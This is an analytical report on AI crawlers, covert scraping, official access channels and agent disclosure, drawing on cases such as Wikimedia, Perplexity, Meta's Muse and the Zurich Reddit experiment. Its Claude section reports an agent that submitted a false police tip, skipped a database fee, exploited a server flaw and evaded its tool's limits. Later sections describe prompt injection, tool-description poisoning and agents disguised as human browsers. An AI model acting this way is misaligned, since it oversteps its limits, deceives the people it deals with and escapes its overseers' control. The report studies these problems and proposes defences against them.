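Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots generate at least 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. Wikimedia's regional data centers keep copies of recently opened pages. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, while crawlers also open obscure ones, which the regional centers have to fetch from a core data center, and this costs more. Bandwidth for images and other media grew by 50% from January 2024, mostly because of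 programs that scrape pictures for AI models.

These figures measure load, and some of the bots behind them identify themselves. The figures still show that crawlers visit the live pages despite the free downloads. Willison wrote that there is "really no excuse for crawling Wikipedia" when it offers so many bulk downloads.

The Wikipedia editor HaeB replied to Mueller and colleagues that an important download was missing. There had been no public dump of the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons for over a decade, and HaeB couldn't find a paid product for them either. For a company that wants pictures, Wikimedia's official channel was therefore incomplete, like the feed in the last row of the table.

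But missing image dumps can't explain all of the scraping. Mueller replied that bots also scrape Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review sites, as well as content that is in the dumps or the paid service. She thought scrapers probably preferred tools that work on any site to ones made for Wikimedia. This matches the third row of the table, where a general-purpose scraper makes covert access easy.

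According to developer session notes in Wikimedia's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, Wikimedia staff said that text dumps hadn't helped with bots, so image dumps probably wouldn't either: "Carrots without sticks won't work." They also said that most companies were already scraping instead of using the APIs. But a participant from Wikimedia Finland wanted an image dump, because downloading about a petabyte of Commons files for a research project would take three months.

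Wikimedia has since set new rate limits on its APIs and directs high-volume users to Enterprise, among other options. Its updated robot policy also limits media downloads to 25 megabits per second. At that speed, a petabyte would take about ten years to download, so anyone who wants a complete copy of Commons has to get an exception or break the rule. Wikimedia does grant exceptions, but a strict limit on official access can make covert access more attractive unless the site also gets better at catching scrapers.

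Wikipedia's case shows that free official access isn't enough to end scraping, but not how much scraping there would be without the dumps. A company that downloads the dumps and never crawls Wikipedia doesn't appear in the crawler figures, and nobody has counted these companies.

### Code hosting and documentation sites

Programmers usually store code in repositories managed by Git, a system that records every change. A single Git command can copy a whole public repository, including its history, so a company that wants code for training can get it faster that way than by opening web pages.

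Crawlers open web pages even when official access is available. Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting site SourceHut, complained in 2025 that they requested every page of every log and every commit (recorded change) in every repository. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) cites him among many open-source developers whose sites struggle with aggressive AI crawlers.

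A likely reason crawlers request every commit is that they follow links from page to page without recognizing a repository, and their operators haven't configured them to copy it with Git. Some crawlers may also want material that Git doesn't copy, such as bug reports and discussions, but that wouldn't explain requests for every commit. An operator that crawls millions of sites may never compare official and covert access for any particular site, although the model assumes it does.

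Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects and describes itself as generally friendly to bots, made a similar complaint. In a 2024 post that Willison quotes, its co-founder Eric Holscher wrote that AI crawlers were pulling content aggressively, apparently without basic checks. Read the Docs wasn't trying to keep these crawlers out, so their operators had no reason to disguise them, but permission to crawl didn't stop badly written crawlers from making excessive requests.

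This suggests that a standard way to find official channels could help more than another channel on one site. If every code-hosting site used the same file to explain how to copy a repository, a crawler operator would only have to write the software once. Poppy attempts much the same for agents that deal with companies.

### Reddit's paid access

Unlike Wikimedia, Reddit charges for access. It began charging heavy users of its API in 2023, and Google later signed a $60 million content licensing deal with it, according to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025). Reddit has also sued Anthropic for allegedly using its data without permission, a dispute that *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* cites.

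Selling access therefore brought Reddit at least one large customer but didn't prevent disputes with others. This fits the model, since operators value the same data differently and face different penalties. But it isn't strong support, because a lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and neither the suit nor the Google deal shows what price another company would have accepted.

### Which bots follow robots.txt

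Studies of robots.txt give more systematic evidence about whether operators follow a site's stated rules. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analyzed 40 days of logs from 36 websites at their institution. On one site they changed the robots.txt file several times and measured how well bots followed each version.

Average compliance was 62% when the file required bots to wait between requests, 31% when it allowed them into only one section, and 26% when it banned them entirely. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, as the model would predict, because an operator loses only some time by waiting but gets no content if its bot stays out. But a slow bot can obey a waiting rule without reading it, so the 62% may include some accidental compliance. The rule changes also took place on a single university site, and the rates could be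 quite different for a newspaper or a shop.

Kim and colleagues also found large differences between bots, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. An average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular operator will do.

These rates mostly cover bots that give their names. A bot that names itself but ignores the file is still scraping covertly, though the site can identify and block it. Disguised bots are a harder problem and were the subject of a public dispute in August 2025.

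### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising some of its crawling. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they blocked its declared bots.

Cloudflare tested Perplexity by setting up several new websites that no search engine had listed, with robots.txt files telling all bots to stay out. It then asked Perplexity questions about the sites, and Perplexity answered with details from their pages. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived from software that looked like an ordinary browser and used changing network addresses. It estimated that this undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read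 robots.txt and stopped.

Perplexity replied that its agents act only when a user makes a specific request, and fetch only what they need to answer it. It also said that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity uses "occasionally", and that the 3 to 6 million daily requests were unrelated traffic.

The second objection may well apply to the estimate of daily requests, since many companies can use the same cloud browser. It is a less convincing explanation of the test, because Perplexity's answers contained details from sites that almost nobody else knew about. The first objection does apply to the test, in which every fetch followed a user's question, but it concerns whether robots.txt should cover such fetches. It doesn't justify changing a bot's identity after a site has blocked it.

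Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the undeclared crawler. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in the dispute (Contrary Research, 2025). A month earlier, it had begun testing pay per crawl, which is worth more to publishers if they believe AI companies will otherwise take their pages without asking.

The test sites refused all bots and offered no official alternative. The result is evidence that a refusal in robots.txt can fail, but it doesn't show whether Perplexity would have used an official channel, paid or free, if there had been one.

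### Fetchers in autumn 2026

A newer study, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), tested whether fetchers read robots.txt at all. From September 15 to November 10, 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on two websites they controlled. Each page's address contained a label for the service being tested, so the team could tell which service had caused a request even if the fetcher didn't identify itself.

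| Fetcher | How it identified itself | Typical requests per question | Requested robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No |
| xAI | As an ordinary browser on a Mac | 6 | No |

OpenAI's result differs from the one Cloudflare got a year earlier, when ChatGPT's fetcher stopped at the robots.txt file. In between, on December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI now says that the rules may not apply because a user starts each visit. Google and Perplexity take a similar position on their user-triggered fetchers, while Anthropic says that all its bots follow the file. A site owner who considers the rules binding will count a ChatGPT-User visit to a disallowed page as a violation, but OpenAI won't, so measured rates of covert scraping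 can depend on whose interpretation is used.

If ChatGPT-User doesn't request a site's robots.txt file, that is strong evidence that it isn't following the file, but not proof, because OpenAI could get the rules through another of its bots. In 2025, TollBit saw OAI-SearchBot request the robots.txt file of a test site that ChatGPT-User was also visiting.

xAI's result is more informative about why operators hide. The requests came from more than a thousand networks, and in a sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies. But both test sites allowed every crawler to read every page, so xAI's fetcher had no restriction to get around. It probably works the same way on every site. If so, a site that opens an official channel may see no change in these requests until xAI changes its software for the web as a whole.

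### TollBit's figures on ignored rules

TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers, has the longest series of figures on bots ignoring sites' rules. It counts a bypass whenever an AI bot requests a page that the site's robots.txt disallows, regardless of whether the operator says it has to comply.

| Period | TollBit's result |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 3.3% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt |
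| March 2025 | More than 26 million bypasses in the month |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% of AI bot requests |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 30% of AI bot requests, and 42% for ChatGPT-User |
| First half of 2026, Europe | About 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages |

TollBit's report for the first quarter of 2025 gives the March count, and Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping* gives the late-2025 figures. The 2026 figure covers only one region and one kind of bot, so it doesn't show that bypassing fell by half.

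The rise from 3.3% to 30% could have happened without bots becoming more likely to ignore robots.txt. Suppose a fetcher ignores robots.txt and makes 1,000 requests a day, 33 of them to sites that disallow it. Its bypass rate is 3.3%. If more sites then disallow it, so that 300 of its requests go to such sites, the rate rises to 30% even though the fetcher hasn't changed. Publishers did add many such rules over this period.

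The mix of bots also changed between the second and last quarters of 2025. Requests from training crawlers fell by about 15%, while requests from bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions rose by about 33%. Several companies think robots.txt doesn't apply to user-triggered fetches, so this shift alone would increase the bypass rate.

Low rates can mislead in the same way. PPC Land points out that an agent can't break a rule that nobody has written, and only 9% of European sites in TollBit's data disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. TollBit's sample may also be unusual. TollBit found that the median European site had its rules ignored nearly three times as often as the median North American one, but Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that neither Cloudflare nor DataDome saw the same pattern of scraping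 in its own data. Only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in TollBit's sample were European.

The series also leaves out much of the disguised traffic, because TollBit can count only the bots it identifies. Requests from Perplexity's declared bots fell by 19% in one quarter of 2025, and TollBit suggested that Perplexity might have moved to outside scrapers or disguised ones. If that happened, recorded bypasses could have fallen while covert scraping increased.

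TollBit sells a paywall for bots and licensed access to publishers' pages, so high bypass rates help its sales, much as the Perplexity dispute could help Cloudflare's. Its data is still worth using, but the same measurements from a source with no commercial interest in the results would be a useful check.

According to TollBit, ChatGPT-User made 88% more requests per page to publishers with OpenAI licensing deals than to those without in the second quarter of 2025, up from 10% more the quarter before. These were declared requests, and the deals may have allowed them, so they aren't evidence of more covert scraping. The deals also may not have caused the difference, since OpenAI could have made them with the publishers whose articles its users ask about most. But the difference does show why a site shouldn't expect a license to reduce the number of bot visits.

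TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, doubts that blocking will make covert access much more expensive. He told Digiday that most sites can use only one security provider because of cost and delay, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools. If he is right, the second row of the model's table will be hard to achieve, and sites will have to keep their prices low to attract operators that could scrape instead.

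### How to test for a causal effect

The cases above don't show what would have happened without the official channel. Wikimedia might be scraped far more without its data dumps, or about the same amount. A better test would follow many sites that open a channel at different times and compare them with similar sites that haven't opened one yet.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) used this approach to study blocking. News publishers began to block AI crawlers in mid-2023, and about 75% of those in the sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Because they started at different times, the study could compare changes in site visits at publishers that had just begun blocking with changes at those that hadn't, a method called difference-in-differences. PPC Land reports that blocking reduced the publishers' weekly traffic by roughly 7% within six weeks. A test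 of official access would use the date each site opened its channel and count disguised requests rather than visits.

Suppose disguised requests fall from 100 to 90 a day at shops that open an official channel, but rise from 100 to 120 at similar shops that don't. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the channel prevented 30 requests a day, because the shops that opened it received 90 instead of 120. Comparing only those shops' requests before and after would put the reduction at 10.

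That assumption about trends needs checking. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), a study of websites and Google's AI Overviews, compared how often Google cited sites that block Google-Extended and sites that block no AI crawler. After August 31, the blocking sites gained 1.10 points relative to the others, but they had already gained 0.60 points before that date, so part of the later gain may have continued an existing trend. The result also depended on a few very large sites. Without the study's cap of 50 results per domain, the gain became a loss of 2.60 points, and leaving out the ten largest sites turned it back into a gain. A study of scraping would have the same problem if one huge site received most of the disguised requests.

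Sites often introduce blocking together with official access, so the effects of each need to be measured separately. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) describes publishers that now refuse bots by default. If one of them also starts to sell a feed and scraping falls, either or both changes could be the cause. The clearest design would randomly assign willing sites to four groups: an official channel, stronger blocking, both, or neither. It would show whether Wikimedia's staff are right that incentives to use official channels need to be backed by enforcement. A company with as many customers as Cloudflare could run such a trial, preferably with outside researchers analyzing the results.

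Even with random assignment, the groups could affect each other. An operator that meets stronger blocking at one shop might scrape the same product details from another shop in the comparison group. Scraping would then fall in one group and rise in the other, so comparing the two would overstate the benefit for the web as a whole. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning competing sites to the same group.

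The hardest part of measuring covert scraping is counting requests from programs that look like people. Wikipedia recorded unusually high traffic in May and June 2025 and at first counted it as human. Heise's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human* reports that Wikipedia, after updating its detection system, attributed a large part of the increase to bots built to look like human visitors. A site that updated its detection in the same month it opened an official channel could mistake better detection for more scraping. Researchers would need to apply the same detection rules to logs from before and after the channel opened.

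Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by using test sites that people have no reason to visit. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) used unadvertised websites, so almost every visitor was a bot, even if it looked human. But these sites don't attract the same scrapers as a newspaper or a shop, because they contain little that anyone would pay for. They are most useful for learning to recognize disguised bots, so that researchers can then measure how many visit ordinary sites.

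Another method is to trace the content. Chen and colleagues put a unique code on each test page and asked AI services to repeat it. If a site gave every visitor a different code, a code in an AI answer would show which request obtained the page, even if that request looked human or came from an outside scraping company. This works for pages that a service uses to answer questions, but less well for training data, because a model may never repeat a code from it.

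Tracing would also help because fewer requests don't always mean less use. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer different users' questions from the same stored copy of a page, and that a copy can remain in use for anywhere from 30 minutes to more than a day. If one of these companies stored pages for longer, a site would receive fewer requests even though its content appeared in just as many answers.

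## Deception by agents and deception of agents

A program that looks like a person in a site's logs may be a scraper, but it may also be returning a jacket, arguing on a forum or filling in a form by mistake. Whether a dedicated interface would reduce this disguise depends on what the program's operator gains from having it pass as a person. Dedicated interfaces also affect how site owners can deceive agents, because owners can use them to give agents text that customers never read.

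### Why an agent might pass as a person

The most common reason for an agent to pose as human is probably to avoid being blocked. The operator only cares that the site lets the agent in, not whether anyone believes it is human. If shop.example opens a returns function to agents, an operator whose users want to return jackets can identify its agent openly without losing anything. It still has a reason to disguise the agent for tasks the interface doesn't cover, and on any site that blocks agents that identify themselves.

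An agent may also pass as a person to influence people who would discount what a machine wrote. A hotel review or a political argument carries more weight if readers think someone with relevant experience wrote it. Better access to the site would not remove the reason for this disguise, which is meant to deceive readers rather than the server. Operators would lose the influence they want if they used a channel that labeled their posts as automated.

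Disguising an agent can also help its operator avoid blame. If an agent returns the wrong item through an ordinary browser session, the retailer's log records the return as the customer's, and the customer has to explain the mistake. An official channel would record which company ran the agent and what the customer allowed it to do. Operators that expect complaints will avoid such a channel, though those that expect to be in the right may welcome the record.

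### Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse

Meta released Muse in the United States in early September 2026, and people downloaded it more than 730,000 times within five days. Amazon blocked it late on September 20. *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant* (Gruber, 2026) quotes the notice that Muse users saw, which called Muse an "unauthorized AI agent".

According to Bishop, Amazon complained that Meta had never told it that the Muse agent would use its store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and save customers' credentials. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in their HTTP requests (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*). Amazon also objected that Muse could open a customer's account pages and purchase history, although Muse does so only when the user asks.

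Meta describes a more careful design, in which each user's Muse runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it apart from the rest of Meta's systems. A second agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions such as purchases and prevents Muse from directly reading card numbers and passwords. Deutscher notes that Meta could in theory still access the data in a user's Muse, but was testing a version meant to make this impossible.

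Both accounts can be true, because Meta's system could store a customer's Amazon password and still hide it from the AI model, much as Charles's kit for Poppy does. Amazon sees this as an outside company holding its customers' credentials, while Meta sees it as protection against a web page that tricks the model.

None of these safeguards addresses the complaint about identification. Meta could have added the required text, but that would have made Muse easy to block, and Amazon had already asked Meta to exclude its store from Muse. Meta did have a reason to identify Muse to Walmart, which blocked it only by accident, because Muse would have done better there if it had been recognizable.

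Some of Muse's requests began to carry signatures about three weeks after Amazon's block. The signatures should help at companies like Walmart and Home Depot, but they may change nothing at Amazon, which also wants agents to respect its decision not to take part. Perplexity had earlier refused to identify its Comet agent to Amazon, and an operator that expects to be refused either way has little reason to identify its agent.

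Gruber objects that Amazon wouldn't, and apparently couldn't, stop a human assistant from shopping for someone. He suggests Amazon would likely answer that it won't let Meta's software gather purchasing data across its store. The two cases do differ, because a human assistant learns what one household buys, while Meta could learn what hundreds of thousands of households buy. But Amazon's objection would then be to who runs the agent, so honest identification can't remove it.

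### What agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiled public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.

Only 7 of the 30 agents had published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could check. Six explicitly used strings like Chrome's and home or local network connections, which made their traffic look like a person's. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests, though Google and Meta now sign some requests too. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

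These counts are based on documentation. Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behaved, so an agent with no documented disclosure may still disclose. The developers of only four agents sent substantive comments on their entries, so some errors may remain. The Index also includes 13 business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the company using the agent.

An agent can disclose what it is to a website's server and still pass as a person with everyone it writes to. A signature in an HTTP header identifies the agent to the site's software, but people who read the agent's comments on the site never see that signature.

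### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

For about four months in late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than 1,000 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The experiment relied on readers not knowing that AI wrote the comments, which the forum's rules prohibited without disclosure. The models wrote as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after protests, the researchers agreed not to publish their results.

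An official channel would not have helped the researchers, since anyone can already open a Reddit account and post. If Reddit had offered free accounts for AI research, clear labels would have made them unsuitable for the study. A comment based on the experience of surviving a rape loses its force when it is labeled as written by software, and the researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They wanted knowledge, but a company or government using the same accounts to influence votes or sales would have the same reason to refuse the label.

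The experiment didn't include readers who saw labeled comments, so it doesn't show how much a label would have reduced the comments' effect. Readers might discount an AI's argument less than the researchers assumed. An operator with good arguments would then lose little influence by disclosing its use of AI, while one that relies on invented experiences would lose most of its influence.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

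An agent can also pass as a person when nobody had a reason to want it to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites.

In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Although the site gave no description of the killer, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

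Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Lists of forbidden actions tend to have gaps like this. A list of permitted functions is safer, because an agent that can only search orders and call `start_return` can't send a tip to the police. But the operator has to build that limit into the agent's software. Even if a police department published a function for agents, its ordinary tip form would still be on the page, and an agent without such a limit could fill it in.

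In other cases, Claude got around a restriction. In one, it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). In others, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or evaded limits in its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of these behaviors "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

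This weakens the assumption, in the earlier model of official and covert access, that the operator decides whether to pay or hide. Anthropic's model avoided the state agency's fee while working on a task, without Anthropic having decided that it should. Even if an operator signs every request, sets aside a budget and intends to follow each site's terms, its agent might still treat a price as an obstacle to get around.

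An agent that can finish its task through an official channel has no reason to try a workaround. But every limit in that channel, such as a daily quota or a permission the user withheld, gives it one. This is another reason for sites to enforce limits on their own servers. Operators can help by training models to stop and report when a site refuses a request, and Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such misbehavior less likely.

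Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how common these actions are. Rijo points out that the company investigated itself and gave no number of incidents or share of test runs. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and is still reviewing records of its models' work. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably detects such behavior.

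### False function descriptions

The jacket agent picks `start_return` because of its name and description. Suppose the description says the refund will go to the original card, but the retailer's code issues store credit. A customer would probably notice "store credit" on a confirmation page. The agent may have only the function's reply to read, and that could be as misleading as the description.

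*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines ways to exploit functions in WebMCP. An attacker can change the set of functions while the agent is working, for example by replacing a genuine function after the agent has read the list. This doesn't require a malicious instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for such instructions would miss it. An attacker can also falsify the details that describe a function, such as its purpose or the hint that it only reads data. In the paper's experiments, some of these details affected an agent's choice more than others.

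MCP has similar weaknesses. An AI application may be connected to several servers, and the model uses their descriptions to choose between functions. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a description can influence that choice by falsely claiming that a function is "premium" or that the agent must first call another function. A description can also contain instructions that the model reads but human reviewers don't see (*MCP-38*, 2026). *MCPThreatHive* (2026) reports that researchers have shown such wording can bias models towards an attacker's function even when a trusted alternative is available.

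These papers mostly catalog what an attacker could do, so they are weak evidence of how often shops or their rivals do it. Milder forms may be more common. A shop that describes its function as "the recommended way to buy winter jackets" is only advertising, but a model might treat the claim as fact.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the placing of text where an AI model will read it, to make the model follow someone else's instructions. It works on ordinary pages as well as in functions. For example, a review at shop.example could tell AI assistants to recommend a different brand. The model receives both the review and the user's request as text, so it may treat the review as an instruction rather than as information.

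Such text is already on the web. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) describes two scans that found tens of thousands of pages with instructions for AI readers. Most of the instructions were crude, and the models researchers tested ignored most of them. That is reassuring for an agent that only summarizes pages, but less so for one signed in to a bank, where a single successful instruction could cost the user a lot of money. Staufer and colleagues found documented prompt injection weaknesses in two of the five browser agents in their Index. One was Comet, whose agent could carry out text on a malicious page as a command, as security researchers showed in 2025.

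A dedicated interface can reduce the risk of prompt injection. A function that returns only an order number and a price leaves less room for injected instructions than a page full of reviews, and narrow scopes like Poppy's limit the damage if an injection succeeds.

Some hidden text is useful to agents. An agent that ignored all hidden text would be safer but would miss Cloudflare's pointer to its Markdown pages.

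### Cloaking, decoy pages and prices

Cloaking means showing one version of a page to machines and another to people. Spammers have long used it to fool search engines. Anyone who clicked on the search result could see the difference, but a user who asks an agent a question sees only the answer.

Chen, Chen and Karray built PARALLAX, a system to measure how sites treat declared agents. Comparing copies of a page fetched under two names can reveal different treatment, but pages also change between visits because of advertisements, timestamps and experiments. Without a correction for these changes, the comparison flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

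PARALLAX therefore fetches each page as Chrome before and after its visits under other names, and once more at a random point in between. These fetches show how much the page varies for the same visitor, and PARALLAX counts only differences larger than that. The correction kept false alarms below 1%, and PARALLAX still found 97% of the differences the team planted in a test.

The team applied this to the 10,000 most popular sites. The requests came from the same network and software, and differed only in the name in the user-agent string:

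| Name in the request | Share of sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 21% |
| AI names in general | 18% to 28%, depending on the name |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |

ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites and a different page on 5%. Not all of those differences are deceptive, since some sites prepare a simpler version for programs that don't run scripts. The team found that text written only for agents was rare, although it cites reports from 2026 of sites that served only AI fetchers sponsored text, a defamatory biography and decoy pages.

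A decoy page contains false or worthless text meant to waste a scraper's time or spoil its data. A site's owner may consider this fair treatment for a crawler that ignores robots.txt. But if bot detection misclassifies a customer's agent as a scraper, the agent may give the customer the false text as an answer, and neither the customer nor the site's owner will know why the answer was wrong.

A shop could also charge agents more. It might list the jacket at $80 in a browser and $88 for a declared agent, assuming that people who delegate their shopping don't check prices. PARALLAX would count this as a substituted page, but an auditor would have to rule out innocent explanations, since shops also vary prices by region or to test demand. Some shops might even give agents a discount to win sales. A shop that charged $88 would lose sales when agents compared several shops, but an agent that visited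 only one wouldn't detect the higher price.

Dedicated interfaces could make this kind of difference harder to find. An auditor can compare what two visitors receive at the same web address, but a function's output may have no equivalent on the page to compare it with. Some TAG members wanted agents and people to share the same HTML, partly for accessibility. Sharing it would also let people see what their agents receive.

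### How honesty is penalized

Sites refuse declared agents much more often than they serve them altered pages. An agent might need one page from each of 1,000 popular sites. At the rates in the table, about 210 sites would refuse it if it called itself ChatGPT-User without proof, but only about 5 would if it called itself Firefox. The agent would therefore lose about 205 more pages by declaring itself.

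Part of this penalty is justified, because the researchers' program was only impersonating ChatGPT. For a fairer test, they opened a sample of pages with Anthropic's real fetcher, which connected from a network address that Anthropic publishes. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it.

If the same share applied to the 210 refusals, a verified agent would still face about 48. This estimate is rough because it combines ChatGPT's refusal rate with a result for Anthropic's fetcher. It suggests that proof of identity removes most of the penalty, but that an agent disguised as Firefox would still get about 43 more pages than an honest, verified one.

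Websites refused the unknown research bot far less often than the AI names, perhaps because blocklists don't include it. A start-up's agent may therefore be refused less often if it uses an unfamiliar name that doesn't mention AI than if it clearly states what it is.

Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, found an example of the penalty for agents that identify themselves in informal tests in September 2026. CNN refused a request that named Claude but sent a normal page in reply to an ordinary request. A false name wouldn't have prevented other failures, because the Financial Times and Quora challenged an ordinary script too, and Anthropic's own blocklist stopped Claude from opening the BBC's site before it had sent a request.

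An operator that wants to follow the rules often can't find out in advance where its agent is unwelcome. Chen, Chen and Karray report that robots.txt didn't declare 88% of the refusals they measured for fetchers. These refusals also changed the agents' answers on most of the affected pages.

Penalizing agents that declare themselves can also mislead site owners. If a shop blocks declared agents and half of their operators start identifying them as ordinary browsers, the owner will see far fewer agents in the shop's logs. The owner may conclude that the block worked, even though much of the traffic has only become harder to recognize.

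### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is for sites to treat verified agents at least as well as the disguised ones they fail to catch. If sites also withdrew privileges, such as a higher request limit, from operators that misbehave, verified operators would have something to lose. These measures won't persuade companies like Amazon and Yelp, whose objections go beyond identification.

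Regular audits could expose hidden refusals and cloaking. Outsiders can repeat PARALLAX's measurements from their own networks, but they can't send requests from OpenAI's addresses or with its signature, so they need the AI companies' help to see how sites treat verified agents. PARALLAX also avoids login pages and shopping carts, where a misleading price or function could do the most harm. An audit of an MCP server can quickly go out of date. *MCPThreatHive* notes that MCP has no built-in way to tie a function's description to the version an auditor checked.

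An operator could check for cloaking by fetching a second copy of each page while identifying itself as a browser. That would catch some altered pages, but the operator would have to send disguised requests, which sites complain about. An agent in the user's own browser can do better by comparing a function's answer with the page on the screen, provided the page shows the same information.

The agent's software could save the description of each function that changes something, and ask the user again if the description changes. This would catch a function that somebody replaced during a task, but not one whose description was false from the start. A signed record of the terms, such as "refund of $80 to the original card", would at least give the customer evidence if they received store credit instead.

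Forums need to protect their readers more than their servers. They can require agents to label their comments, and operators who don't intend to deceive may comply, especially if labeled accounts get better tools. But the Zurich researchers broke a disclosure rule that the Reddit forum already had. Personhood credentials wouldn't solve this, because an operator needs only one account to tell a false story.

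## Whether dedicated interfaces increase the number of agents

An agent needs only one account to tell a false story, but many other problems depend on volume. A retailer can handle one jacket return, and a software project can handle one mistaken bug report. If dedicated interfaces make agents cheaper to use, sites may get far more returns and mistaken reports, even when every agent identifies itself and follows the rules.

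### Why cheaper tasks mean more tasks

People return things when the refund is worth more than the trouble. Suppose arranging a return costs a customer $15 worth of time and patience. The customer sends back an $80 jacket that doesn't fit but keeps a $12 pair of gloves that don't fit either. If an agent cuts the trouble to $2, the gloves go back too, and the shop gets two returns instead of one. (Somebody still has to pack the parcel, so the real saving would be smaller.)

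*The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes two sources of demand for agents: work that people already do themselves or pay others to do, and tasks that nobody would have thought worth attempting without agents. The new tasks may matter more. An agent can keep trying after repeated failures and can hold many negotiations at once. For example, it could start bargaining in January 2026 over rentals for summer 2027.

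Dedicated interfaces further increase the number of agents by saving tokens and letting agents finish tasks that they now fail. The growth will vary a lot between tasks. For example, many people own gloves that don't fit and might have an agent return them, but few would take an extra flight because an agent can book it.

Public data can't yet show how much dedicated interfaces affect the number of agents. The automated share of web traffic leaves out most function calls, and counts of registered agents include idle ones. Completed tasks would be a better measure, but only the sites and the agents' operators can count them.

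### When growth outweighs the move to official access

Suppose a new interface makes total agent activity grow by a factor G, and a share a of the covert activity moves to the official channel. Then:

covert activity afterwards = covert activity before × G × (1 − a)

Covert activity falls only if G × (1 − a) is less than 1, which means that a has to exceed 1 − 1/G:

| Growth in total activity (G) | Share of covert activity that has to move |
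|---|---|
| 1.5 times | More than 33% |
| 2 times | More than 50% |
| 3 times | More than 67% |
| 10 times | More than 90% |

For example, a shop might get 100 disguised visits a day before it opens its interface. If activity then tripled to 300 visits a day and half of them moved to the interface, 150 disguised visits would remain, which is 50% more than before.

This calculation assumes that new demand splits between covert and official access in the same proportions as old demand. That is probably too pessimistic for returns. If customers send back their gloves only because `start_return` makes it easy, nearly all of those extra returns will go through `start_return`. In the extreme case where all growth is official, covert activity falls as soon as any existing covert use switches to the official interface.

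G is also more useful when calculated separately for each activity. A returns function might triple the number of returns without giving anyone a new reason to scrape product pages. G for scraping would then be close to 1, and even a small move to official access would reduce covert scraping. Better AI models could also increase covert activity during the same months, but the interface wouldn't have caused that growth.

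### Why server load can still fall

More tasks don't always mean more work for the servers. If the number of tasks triples but each one takes a fifth as many requests, the load falls to 3 × 1/5, or 0.6, of its old level. The load would rise only if the number of tasks grew more than fivefold.

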